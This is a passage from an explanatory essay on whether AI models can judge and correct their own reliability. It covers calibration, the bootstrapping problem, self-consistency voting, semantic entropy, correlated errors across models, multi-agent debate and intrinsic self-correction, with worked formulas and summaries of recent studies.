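Self-doubt can also make a good reasoner less accurate. If pilots who are 99% confident are right only half the time, their average Brier score is about 0.49, and lowering their confidence to 50% improves it to 0.25. A pilot whose reasoning is unimpaired would have scored 0.0001, but the same correction worsens her score to 0.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* reports that Horowitz and Schoenfield both call evidence of impaired reasoning predictably misleading for ideal thinkers. A warning of impairment is still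 worth heeding for most pilots, because the unimpaired pilot cannot know that she is the exception.

Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, objects that matching one's credence to one's expected reliability commits the base-rate fallacy, the error of ignoring how probable a claim was to begin with. Suppose 95% of planes on this route carry enough fuel, and the pilot's calculation is right 60% of the time in either case. If it shows enough fuel, her credence should be

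(0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4) = 0.97

A rule that sets her credence to 0.6 discards most of what she knew. Roush's rule seems less vulnerable to this objection, because z is the chance that the claim is true given the agent's confidence in it, not the chance that a calculation is correct. But an agent could repeat the mistake if it estimates z from past questions with different base rates.

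Some philosophers, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, conclude that warnings of this kind shouldn't change the original belief. On one version of the view, the pilot stays confident that she has enough fuel while also believing that her reasoning was probably unsound. Horowitz replies that the pilot would then have to think she had been lucky to reach the right answer. After many such flights, she could also count her apparent successes and conclude that lack of oxygen never affected her.

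### Why can't an agent grade its own answers?

Philosophers call the flaw in that last inference the bootstrapping problem. Jonathan Vogel (2000) and Stewart Cohen (2002) gave well-known accounts of it. In Vogel's example, a driver trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it works. Whenever it reads full, she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After enough readings she concludes the gauge is reliable, though she has never looked in the tank.

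An agent can't learn how reliable it is by grading its answers against its own beliefs. If it counts every answer it believes as true, it will score 100 out of 100. If it uses its credences instead, an agent that said 80% on each of 100 claims will expect 80 to be true and conclude that it is perfectly calibrated, whether 80 of the claims are true or only 60. It learns nothing about its reliability from either result, because it could have predicted both before grading anything.

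A doctor with evidence that he is unreliable has a partial defence against this mistake. If he lowers his confidence in each diagnosis before using it to grade himself, he can't build up a perfect record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is less clear what stops someone who starts with no evidence about their reliability from making the mistake. A language model in a new domain may be in this position.

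An agent can learn more from grading its own answers if it uses a process that might disagree with the original answer. For example, after multiplying two numbers, it can divide the result by one of them and sometimes catch a mistake. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to state confidence that reflects how well its sampled answers agree. The preregistered experiment gave a negative result. The version that worked came from later analysis, so it is weaker evidence.

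### Does a correction carry over to new questions?

Developers who have correct answers can build the correction into the model. For example, they can ask it for an answer and a confidence, then reward it according to a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives honest reports the highest expected reward. After training, the model needs no more correct answers, as long as its confidence before training was off by about the same amount on the training questions as on the questions it gets in use.

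That condition can fail. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. The predictions carried over in part to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there. Sharma and Chopra report that in GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model, average entropy was 0.576 for right answers to graduate-level science questions and 0.580 for wrong answers to problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. A value near 0.58 was therefore typical of right answers on the first test and wrong answers on the second. They also report that five to ten examples are enough to set a simple threshold for stopping early. This takes much less work than retraining, but it still requires known answers.

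*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its method estimates the model's accuracy from its activations, then adjusts other activations so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, and the adjustments that raise or lower stated confidence also worked on other datasets. But setting confidence correctly on new questions also requires the accuracy estimate to be reliable there, and checking that takes at least some questions with known answers.

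## Does asking the same model many times remove its errors?

Unlike recalibration, self-consistency doesn't need questions with known answers. The agent answers the same question many times and takes the most common answer. Wang and colleagues proposed the method in 2022, and it can raise accuracy considerably. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a result in which PaLM-540B, an early Google model, solved 56.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with a single chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains.

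The answers differ because the program running the model picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a mistake in one chain of reasoning may not recur in the next. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem tend to differ from one another because there are many ways to get it wrong, while the correct chains all end at the same number. The vote can therefore succeed even when most of the samples are wrong. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, the correct answer wins easily.

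### When more samples help and when they hurt

Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a question, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The table shows how often a vote picks the correct answer, depending on which answer is correct. Ties are broken at random.

| Samples | If the 0.40 answer is correct | If the 0.35 answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 5 | 44% | 35% |
| 100 | 71% | 28% |
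| 1,000 | 97% | 3% |

The model behaves identically in both columns. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return the answer the model gives most often, which helps if that answer is right and hurts if it is wrong. A vote over only five samples does no harm in the right-hand column because it mainly lowers the chance of returning the least likely answer.

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the general result for two competing answers. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the correct answer gets more votes than its rival approaches 1 if the model gives it more often, and 0 if the model gives it less often. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) adds a bound on how quickly this happens. If a model has m possible answers and its favourite leads the runner-up by a margin γ, a vote over K samples returns the favourite with a probability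 of at least

1 − (m − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

With three answers and a margin of 0.05, as in the table, this guarantees the favourite a 95% chance of winning only after about 2,950 samples. With a margin of 0.30, 82 samples are enough.

Voting therefore removes errors that vary from sample to sample, but makes systematic errors more consistent. If a model favours a wrong answer, a single sample will still occasionally be right, but a vote over a thousand samples almost never will be.

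Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. He drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, a vote over all 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single answer. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 66 or 70 percentage points. These questions were very hard for models of this size, and Llama's accuracy without voting was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Voting would hurt on far fewer questions for a model that usually favours the right answer.

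Ideally, an agent would vote only on questions where voting helps. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of samples for each question would add 10 to 14 points over a single answer, but making that choice requires knowing the correct answers. He tried a rule that accepted an answer if at least six of eight samples agreed on it, and otherwise voted over all 64 samples. This was no more accurate than always voting over all 64.

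### What the samples are evidence of

After a thousand samples, an agent knows to within about three percentage points how often the model gives each answer. It still can't tell which column of the table describes its situation, because the samples would look the same in both. The samples depend on the world only through the network and the prompt, so by the data-processing inequality they can't add information about the world beyond what the network and the prompt already contain.

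Repeated samples can still be useful, because a single sample doesn't show which answer the model gives most often. Finding that answer is a computation, and it improves accuracy if the model's most common answers are usually right. To know whether they are, an agent needs a record of how often such answers have been right before.

Ten matching samples are also much weaker evidence than the ten independent witnesses in the earlier example, because a question that misleads the model once will often mislead it again.

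In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that people can also gain from guessing twice. The average of a person's two guesses at a quantity was more accurate than either guess, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Suppose someone's guesses centre on a figure 6 points too high and scatter around it with a standard deviation of 8. The expected squared error of one guess is 6² + 8² = 100. Averaging two independent guesses halves the second term and gives 68. Averaging more guesses cannot bring the expected squared error below 36, because they all share the same bias.

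Another person's guesses may be biased in the opposite direction, so averaging across people can reduce that remaining error too. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) considers whether crowds of language models benefit in the same way, and predicts that they benefit more when their errors are less correlated.

### Can disagreement among samples reveal errors?

Even if voting can't correct a wrong answer, scattered samples might warn the agent not to trust it. Semantic entropy is a common measure of this scatter. A program groups the sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares p:

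H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, a model that answers Canberra twelve times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once has an entropy of about 0.91 bits. One that answers Sydney all fifteen times has an entropy of zero. The second model is wrong, even though low entropy would normally suggest a reliable answer.

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy separately on errors that varied between samples and errors that recurred in every sample. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the variable errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the recurring ones. Scores can fall below 0.5 because recurring errors have almost no entropy,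 while right answers often have a little.

Agreement is also a weak guide when the two kinds of error are mixed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The correlation between agreement and the majority answer being right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, the full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were slightly more accurate. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions, and the larger model's answers again agreed more often without being more accurate.

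These models answer without the long reasoning that more recent models are trained to produce. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without it. He compared each model with itself, so neither training nor size could explain any difference. He drew eight answers to each of 1,171 questions and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question would match.

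Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from an average of 37% to 14%. Althoubi finds that these two effects roughly cancel out. On that set of mathematics problems, voting over eight samples recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy whether or not the models reasoned. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer errors, but repeated sampling is less likely to expose the ones that remain.

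### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An answer from another model is new evidence, and it is more valuable if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. The overlap was greater for models from the same company. It was also greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

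Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's recurring errors. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because Tan and colleagues' figure includes questions that Llama got right, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model may often be right where the first is reliably wrong, but still tend to repeat the first model's mistake when it is wrong too.

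Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, give a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a vote. If N voters' answers have a correlation of ρ, the vote is worth about as much as one among

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language models used as judges. The formula gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges, which matches their own estimate. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

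A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) considers using one model to overrule another's majority answer on competition mathematics. This can help a weaker model, but the comparisons don't establish that it beats using the more accurate model alone. Finding out which model is more accurate requires testing them on questions with known answers.

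### Does debate add anything to a vote?

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own over one or more rounds. They then vote. When the agents are copies of the same model, as they often are, the debate brings in no outside information, but one copy might notice another's mistake.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a simple vote among five copies of one model. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday situations, common sense and judging which of two replies people would prefer. In some debates each agent read every other agent's answer, in others it read only some of them, and in others a central agent combined the answers. The debates lasted two, three or five rounds. The table shows average accuracy across the seven benchmarks.

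| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Best debate setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Longer debates were generally no better. When every Qwen agent read all the answers, average accuracy fell from 0.74 after two rounds to 0.71 after five. Qwen's overall gap between voting and debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting got 99% of the answers right and two rounds of that debate got 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting and debate both average about 0.73. Llama's vote still beats debate when arithmetic is excluded, 0.70 to 0.67. Debate did slightly better than voting on the medical questions when Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist (0.84 against 0.82).

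To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. The agent draws a set of answer probabilities from this distribution, then draws an answer using those probabilities. Overall, its chance of giving any answer is that answer's number divided by the sum of all the numbers. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's number for every agent that gave it, including itself.

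Suppose five agents each start with 4 for the correct answer and 6 for the wrong ones, so each has a belief of 0.4 in the correct answer. If four of the five answer correctly, the belief rises to (4 + 4) / (10 + 5) = 0.53. If none do, it falls to 4/15, or 0.27. On average two of the five answer correctly, which leaves the belief at 6/15 = 0.4. In general, if p is the belief, S is the total of the numbers and n is the number of answers read, then

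expected new belief = (S × p + n × p) / (S + n) = p

The belief in the correct answer is therefore a martingale. The proof requires that the agents whose answers an agent reads have, on average, the same belief as that agent. This holds for identical copies that all read one another. This martingale property describes the average result of many debates, whatever the agents expect, while the one discussed earlier concerned what a rational agent expects of its own credences. Choi and colleagues also found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly the same from round to round.

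A vote can still improve on individual agents because it combines their independent answers. If each agent gives one answer with probability 0.4 and every other answer with a lower probability, a large enough vote will almost certainly choose the first answer. Debate makes the agents' answers more alike, so the final vote has less variable error to remove.

However, much of this conclusion is built into the model, because its agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. A sound proof has no more influence than a bad one. The theorem shows that counting answers doesn't help on average, but it leaves open whether good arguments would help. The flat accuracy suggests that these small models got little from the arguments. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) notes that an agent can move toward a wrong answer even when another agent's solution contains useful information.

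### Can debate move agents toward the truth?

Three replies from 2026 each drop one of the model's assumptions.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10, and they give more confident answers more influence instead of counting all answers equally. If confidence is higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones, the expected belief in the correct answer rises. In the example above, suppose right answers count for 1.5 and wrong ones for 1. When two of the five agents are right, the belief in the correct answer rises to (4 + 3) / (10 + 3 + 3) = 0.44 instead of staying at 0.40.

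Zhu and colleagues trained their models to state such confidence and to use the confidence of other agents, with rewards based on the correct answers. They also started each debate with a varied set of answers chosen from ten samples. On graduate-level science questions from outside the training sets, the full method scored 36.1% with Qwen2.5-7B, against 33.5% for a vote, and 35.2% with Llama3.1-8B, against 29.0% for a vote.

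Without such training, weighting votes by confidence may not help. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing it on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of comparisons, none beat a plain vote on any combination of model and benchmark. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3 model, one confidence signal, a high probability for the final answer, predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong answer with reasoning on.

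Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that agents learn only by counting answers. Their agents also assess the arguments, which adds to each answer's number. If this assessment gives the correct answer a larger share than the agent's current belief does, the expected belief in the correct answer rises. Suppose the assessment adds a total of 2 in the same example. Splitting this in proportion to the current belief would give the correct answer 0.8 and leave the expected belief at 0.40. If the correct answer gets 1.2 instead, the expected belief becomes (4 + 1.2 + 2) / (10 + 2 + 5) = 0.42.

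They train this skill by showing a model two of its own solutions to a problem, often with different answers, and rewarding it for reaching the correct answer. They report that this improves debate on mathematics problems. Their theory also suggests why accuracy often peaks early in a debate. The numbers grow with every round, so the same quality of assessment changes an agent's belief less each time, and the agents' answers also become more correlated.

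*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that an agent's belief match the average of those it reads. In its method, one agent leads and consults the others one at a time, and only when its token probabilities suggest that it is unsure. The martingale theorem therefore no longer applies, but that alone doesn't move the leader's belief toward the truth. The proof of an improvement also assumes that a consulted agent is sometimes right, that reading a right answer makes the leader more accurate, and that consulting agents who are all wrong does no harm on average. The second assumption most needs testing, because it requires the leader to recognise a better answer when it reads one.

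## Can a model find its mistakes by rereading its answer?

An agent working alone has no other agents' answers to compare with its own, as it would in a debate. It can still reread and revise its answer without any external signal, which is called intrinsic self-correction.

Rereading changes the model's task from finding an answer to checking one, though it adds no new information about the world. To factor 8,051, a model has to search for the factors, but to check the answer "83 × 97" it only has to multiply. Multiplying would also show that an answer such as 83 × 87 is wrong. Like any further computation, this check can reduce logical uncertainty.

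*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the faulty step, and repairing it. Each part can fail separately. A model may report an error in a correct solution, blame the wrong step, or replace one wrong answer with another. It can also correct an answer without detecting the error, if it solves the problem again from the start and gets it right. Detection is useful even without repair, because an agent can withhold an answer it judges to be wrong.

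### Repairs have to outnumber spoiled answers

A model that revises its answers will usually change some right answers into wrong ones. Let a be the accuracy of its first answers, r the share of wrong answers it repairs, and s the share of right answers it spoils. Then

accuracy after revision = a + (1 − a)r − as

so revision helps only if (1 − a)r is greater than as.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, then rereads its answers and corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones. If it also changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones, it loses 27 and its accuracy rises to 90.3%. If it changes 5%, it loses 45 and its accuracy falls to 88.5%.

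An accurate model has few errors to repair and many right answers to lose, so rereading improves its accuracy only if it spoils very few of those right answers. The table shows the limit for a model that repairs 30% of its errors.

| Accuracy of first answers | Share of right answers it can spoil before revision hurts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

Revision helps only if a is below r / (r + s). For r = 0.3 and s = 0.05, this limit is about 86%. If both rates stayed the same in every round, repeated revision would move the model's accuracy toward 86%, whether it started above or below that.

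A model can repair many of its wrong answers without being able to tell which ones are wrong. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right, and it revises by ignoring its first answer and starting again. It repairs 60% of its wrong answers but also spoils 40% of its right ones. It goes from wrong to right 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6) and from right to wrong equally often, so on average its accuracy stays the same. To become more accurate, a model has to change its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, or answer better the second time.

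### Where the early gains came from

In 2023, researchers reported gains from several methods of self-correction. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its answer over several rounds. In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, then writes and answers questions that check the draft. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning without external feedback and sometimes did worse after revising.

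Some of the earlier gains had depended on access to the correct answers. If a researcher uses the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, so s is zero and accuracy can only rise. The model above would go from 90% to 93%, even if revising every answer would have lowered its accuracy. With this stopping rule, a model that guessed at random on a four-option question, without repeating a guess, would always reach the right answer within four tries.

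Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier study in which a model successfully corrected its own answers on general tasks when its only feedback came from prompting itself. Self-correction worked when models had reliable external feedback or large-scale fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and on a few tasks unusually well suited to it. They also warned that a comparison is unfair if the request to revise contains useful instructions that the original request left out, because the model might have done just as well with those instructions from the start.

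In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) show how much external feedback can contribute. They tested Reflexion, a method in which a model comments on its attempt before trying again, with and without external tools. On grade-school mathematics problems, the models' average accuracy was 86.5% before revision, 67.6% after revision without tools and 89.9% after revision with them.

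Other intrinsic methods did better in their tests. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both raised average accuracy on most of the question sets, and both reached about 92% on the grade-school problems. But simply telling the models to reason step by step also gave 92%, so the gain on those problems may have come from the extra reasoning rather than from rereading.

Tie and colleagues also measured repairs and spoiled answers directly. Using Chain-of-Verification on questions that require combining several facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 52.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tie and colleagues describe this as effective correction with few misjudgments. But by the formula above, these rates raise accuracy only if it starts below 88.6%. Claude's own accuracy on that set was 88.3%, so revision would have barely improved it. This comparison is rough because the answers Claude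 revised seem to have come from several models.

### Tasks on which a second look helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's ability to correct itself depends on the task. They tested five models on logic problems, difficult reasoning questions, expert-level exam questions and word games. The models revised their answers without tools, labels or human help, and on the reasoning and exam questions they wrote a critique of their answers first. Revision raised the score in 31 of 35 combinations of model and test, although many gains were too small to rule out chance.

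The largest gains were on Boolean satisfiability. The model gets a list of clauses such as "x1 is true or x2 is false or x5 is true" and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Twenty variables allow over a million combinations, but checking one combination takes a single pass through the list.

The table compares this task with multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The last two columns are calculated from the counts that Stav and colleagues give.

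| Model and task | Before | After | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

On the BIG-Bench questions, Claude Haiku changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy stayed nearly the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, it kept only 5 of its 22 right answers and correctly answered 22 questions it had previously missed. This looks more like answering again than checking, and the net gain of five questions out of 200 could easily be due to chance.

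Stav and colleagues then compared 23 kinds of task within BIG-Bench Extra Hard. They had two other language models score how easy each kind is to check, and these scores correlated with the average gain from revision at 0.65. Revision raised performance by 13 to 16 percentage points on logic puzzles about who lives where or who is lying, and lowered it by about 4 points on film recommendations. The gain also correlated with the amount of reasoning a task requires, at 0.54.

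Neither score predicts the result reliably. The judges rated the puzzles with the largest gain as harder to check than most tasks, while the task they rated easiest to check gained only 3 points. For individual models, the correlation between checkability and gain ranged from 0.13 to 0.68.

Some of the gain on satisfiability may have come from better instructions, because the request to revise told the model to go through the clauses one by one and the original request did not. Kamoi and colleagues warned about this problem. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with other uses of the same computing time, such as taking a vote among several samples.

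A model can also be too willing to revise. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. An agent can notice this sign of trouble without knowing any correct answers, because it only has to count its revisions.

### When is checking easier than answering?

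*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap, a measure of how much a model's own checking can help. The model answers each question many times, judges every answer and keeps those it approves. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. It approves 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the answers it keeps is

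(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.55

so the gap is about 15 percentage points. If it approved 90% of its wrong answers too, the accuracy would stay at 40% and the gap would be zero. The gap is therefore positive only if the model approves right answers more often than wrong ones. It measures how well a model can choose among its answers, and a model that must repair an answer needs further skills.

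Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one when the question states what a right answer must satisfy. The model only has to test one candidate instead of searching through many, though it still has to do the test correctly. Song and colleagues gave models 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and keeping only the solutions it approved raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing, although checking a sudoku only means looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen far more examples of checking mathematics in training than of checking sudokus.

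Models also tended to rate their own work highly. When Song and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

Factual questions usually offer no such shortcut. If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, nothing in the question lets it test that answer, so it has to consult the same memory that produced it. On 3,610 factual questions, Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one percentage point for all four Qwen2 models, even though the largest answered 41% correctly.

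Recognising a fact can still be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could tell whether a proposed answer was correct before they could produce the answer themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

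Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models for facts that appear only occasionally in public text. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. Recall and checking were both strong for well-documented facts, such as stock market prices. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve either.

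If GPT-5.4 judged its own answers this well, 87% of the scores it approved would be right, compared with 50% of all its answers. It would probably do worse, because the false scores in this test came from the researchers, and a wrong score that the model produces itself is more likely to seem plausible to it. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues found that models were less likely to reject a song wrongly placed at a given rank on a music chart if it had held that rank a week earlier or later. The plausibility of models' own mistakes may explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap when models judged their own answers to factual questions.

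### Do stronger models repair fewer of their errors?

Song and colleagues also had some models check the answers of others. When the checker stayed the same, the gap shrank as the answering model became more capable, because its errors were harder to detect. So a model that gets better at answering may also need to get better at checking to keep finding its own mistakes.

Li reports something similar within single models. Three models attempted 500 of the more complex problems from a set of grade-school math problems. Li collected their wrong answers and asked each model whether its solution was correct. In separate tests, the model revised its solution once, revised it using its own attempt to locate the error as a hint, or went through up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

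| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Number of errors | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Errors detected | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Repaired in one revision | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Repaired with its own hint | 27% | 15% | 13% |
| Repaired within three rounds | 20% | 68% | 61% |

The most accurate model, DeepSeek-Chat, repaired the smallest share of its errors in one revision. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. Most of GPT-3.5's mistakes were calculation slips, which rereading can catch, while DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned badly. But the models classified their own errors, so this evidence depends on the ability Li was testing.

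The difference in repair rates is also uncertain. DeepSeek repaired five of its 30 errors (17%), and the 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% includes the other two models' rates. Stav and colleagues' results are mixed. Of their five models, Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. It repaired the smallest share of its errors on the open-ended questions, about 9%, but one of the largest on the multiple-choice questions, 25%.

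Claude 3 Haiku repaired nearly three times as many errors as it detected, so it probably corrected many of them just by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5's high detection rate may not reflect skill, because Li tested detection only on wrong answers, and a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

The experiment also doesn't measure how many right answers the models would have spoiled. By the break-even formula, one round of revision would have helped GPT-3.5 only if it spoiled less than about 14% of its right answers. For DeepSeek, the limit was about 1%. Even if stronger models could fix the same share of their errors, revising every answer would help them less, because they have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to spoil.

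Li concludes that hints about the location of an error hurt all three models. The results support this for GPT-3.5 and Claude, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with a hint and five without one. The hints came from the models themselves, so many may have pointed to the wrong step.

Small models have trouble explaining an error even when they are given the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters the questions they had got wrong, along with the correct answers. Each model wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, then tried the question again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. Because the models retried only questions they had failed, they could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and part of the gain might have occurred without a hint. Longer hints were associated with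 smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or irrelevant text.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when given the correct answer is unlikely to succeed without it. This seems right when the task is to explain a flaw in the model's own reasoning. It applies less to tasks like satisfiability, where a model can find an unsatisfied clause and fix it without explaining how the mistake arose.

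### Does it matter whose mistake it is?

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by presenting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui starts the model's reply with the wrong answer and lets the model continue.

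The blind spot is the proportion by which accuracy falls when the error is in the model's own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error is in its own reply rather than the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not produce long reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

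These models often had the knowledge to correct the error, but that doesn't show they favour their own work. In one version of the test, the model starts a new reply, and in the other it continues a reply that already contains an answer. Tsui notes that the design can't separate these differences. Tsui therefore makes claims only about a text's role in the conversation, not about who wrote it.

The errors were also not the models' own. Tsui ran a further test with errors that models had made and failed to correct. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to correct at least that share. The blind spot is therefore real, but it may explain only a small part of why models miss their own mistakes.

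An agent can try to avoid the blind spot by putting its answer in a new request, as if somebody else had written it. Stav and colleagues did this in their satisfiability test, giving the model its earlier answer as a "proposed solution" to verify. Most experiments on rereading do something similar, so they may already partly avoid the blind spot.

Tsui traces the problem to training. Many of the conversations that developers use to teach models to follow instructions contain only polished answers. In five such datasets, the typical example had no words that might signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". After Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

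Adding "Wait" after the error worked even better, reducing the blind spot by 89% on average without any training. But every test item contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often adding it would lead a model to abandon a right answer. An agent that doesn't know which of its answers are wrong would have to add the word to all of them, including the right ones.

### Models that check themselves before they answer

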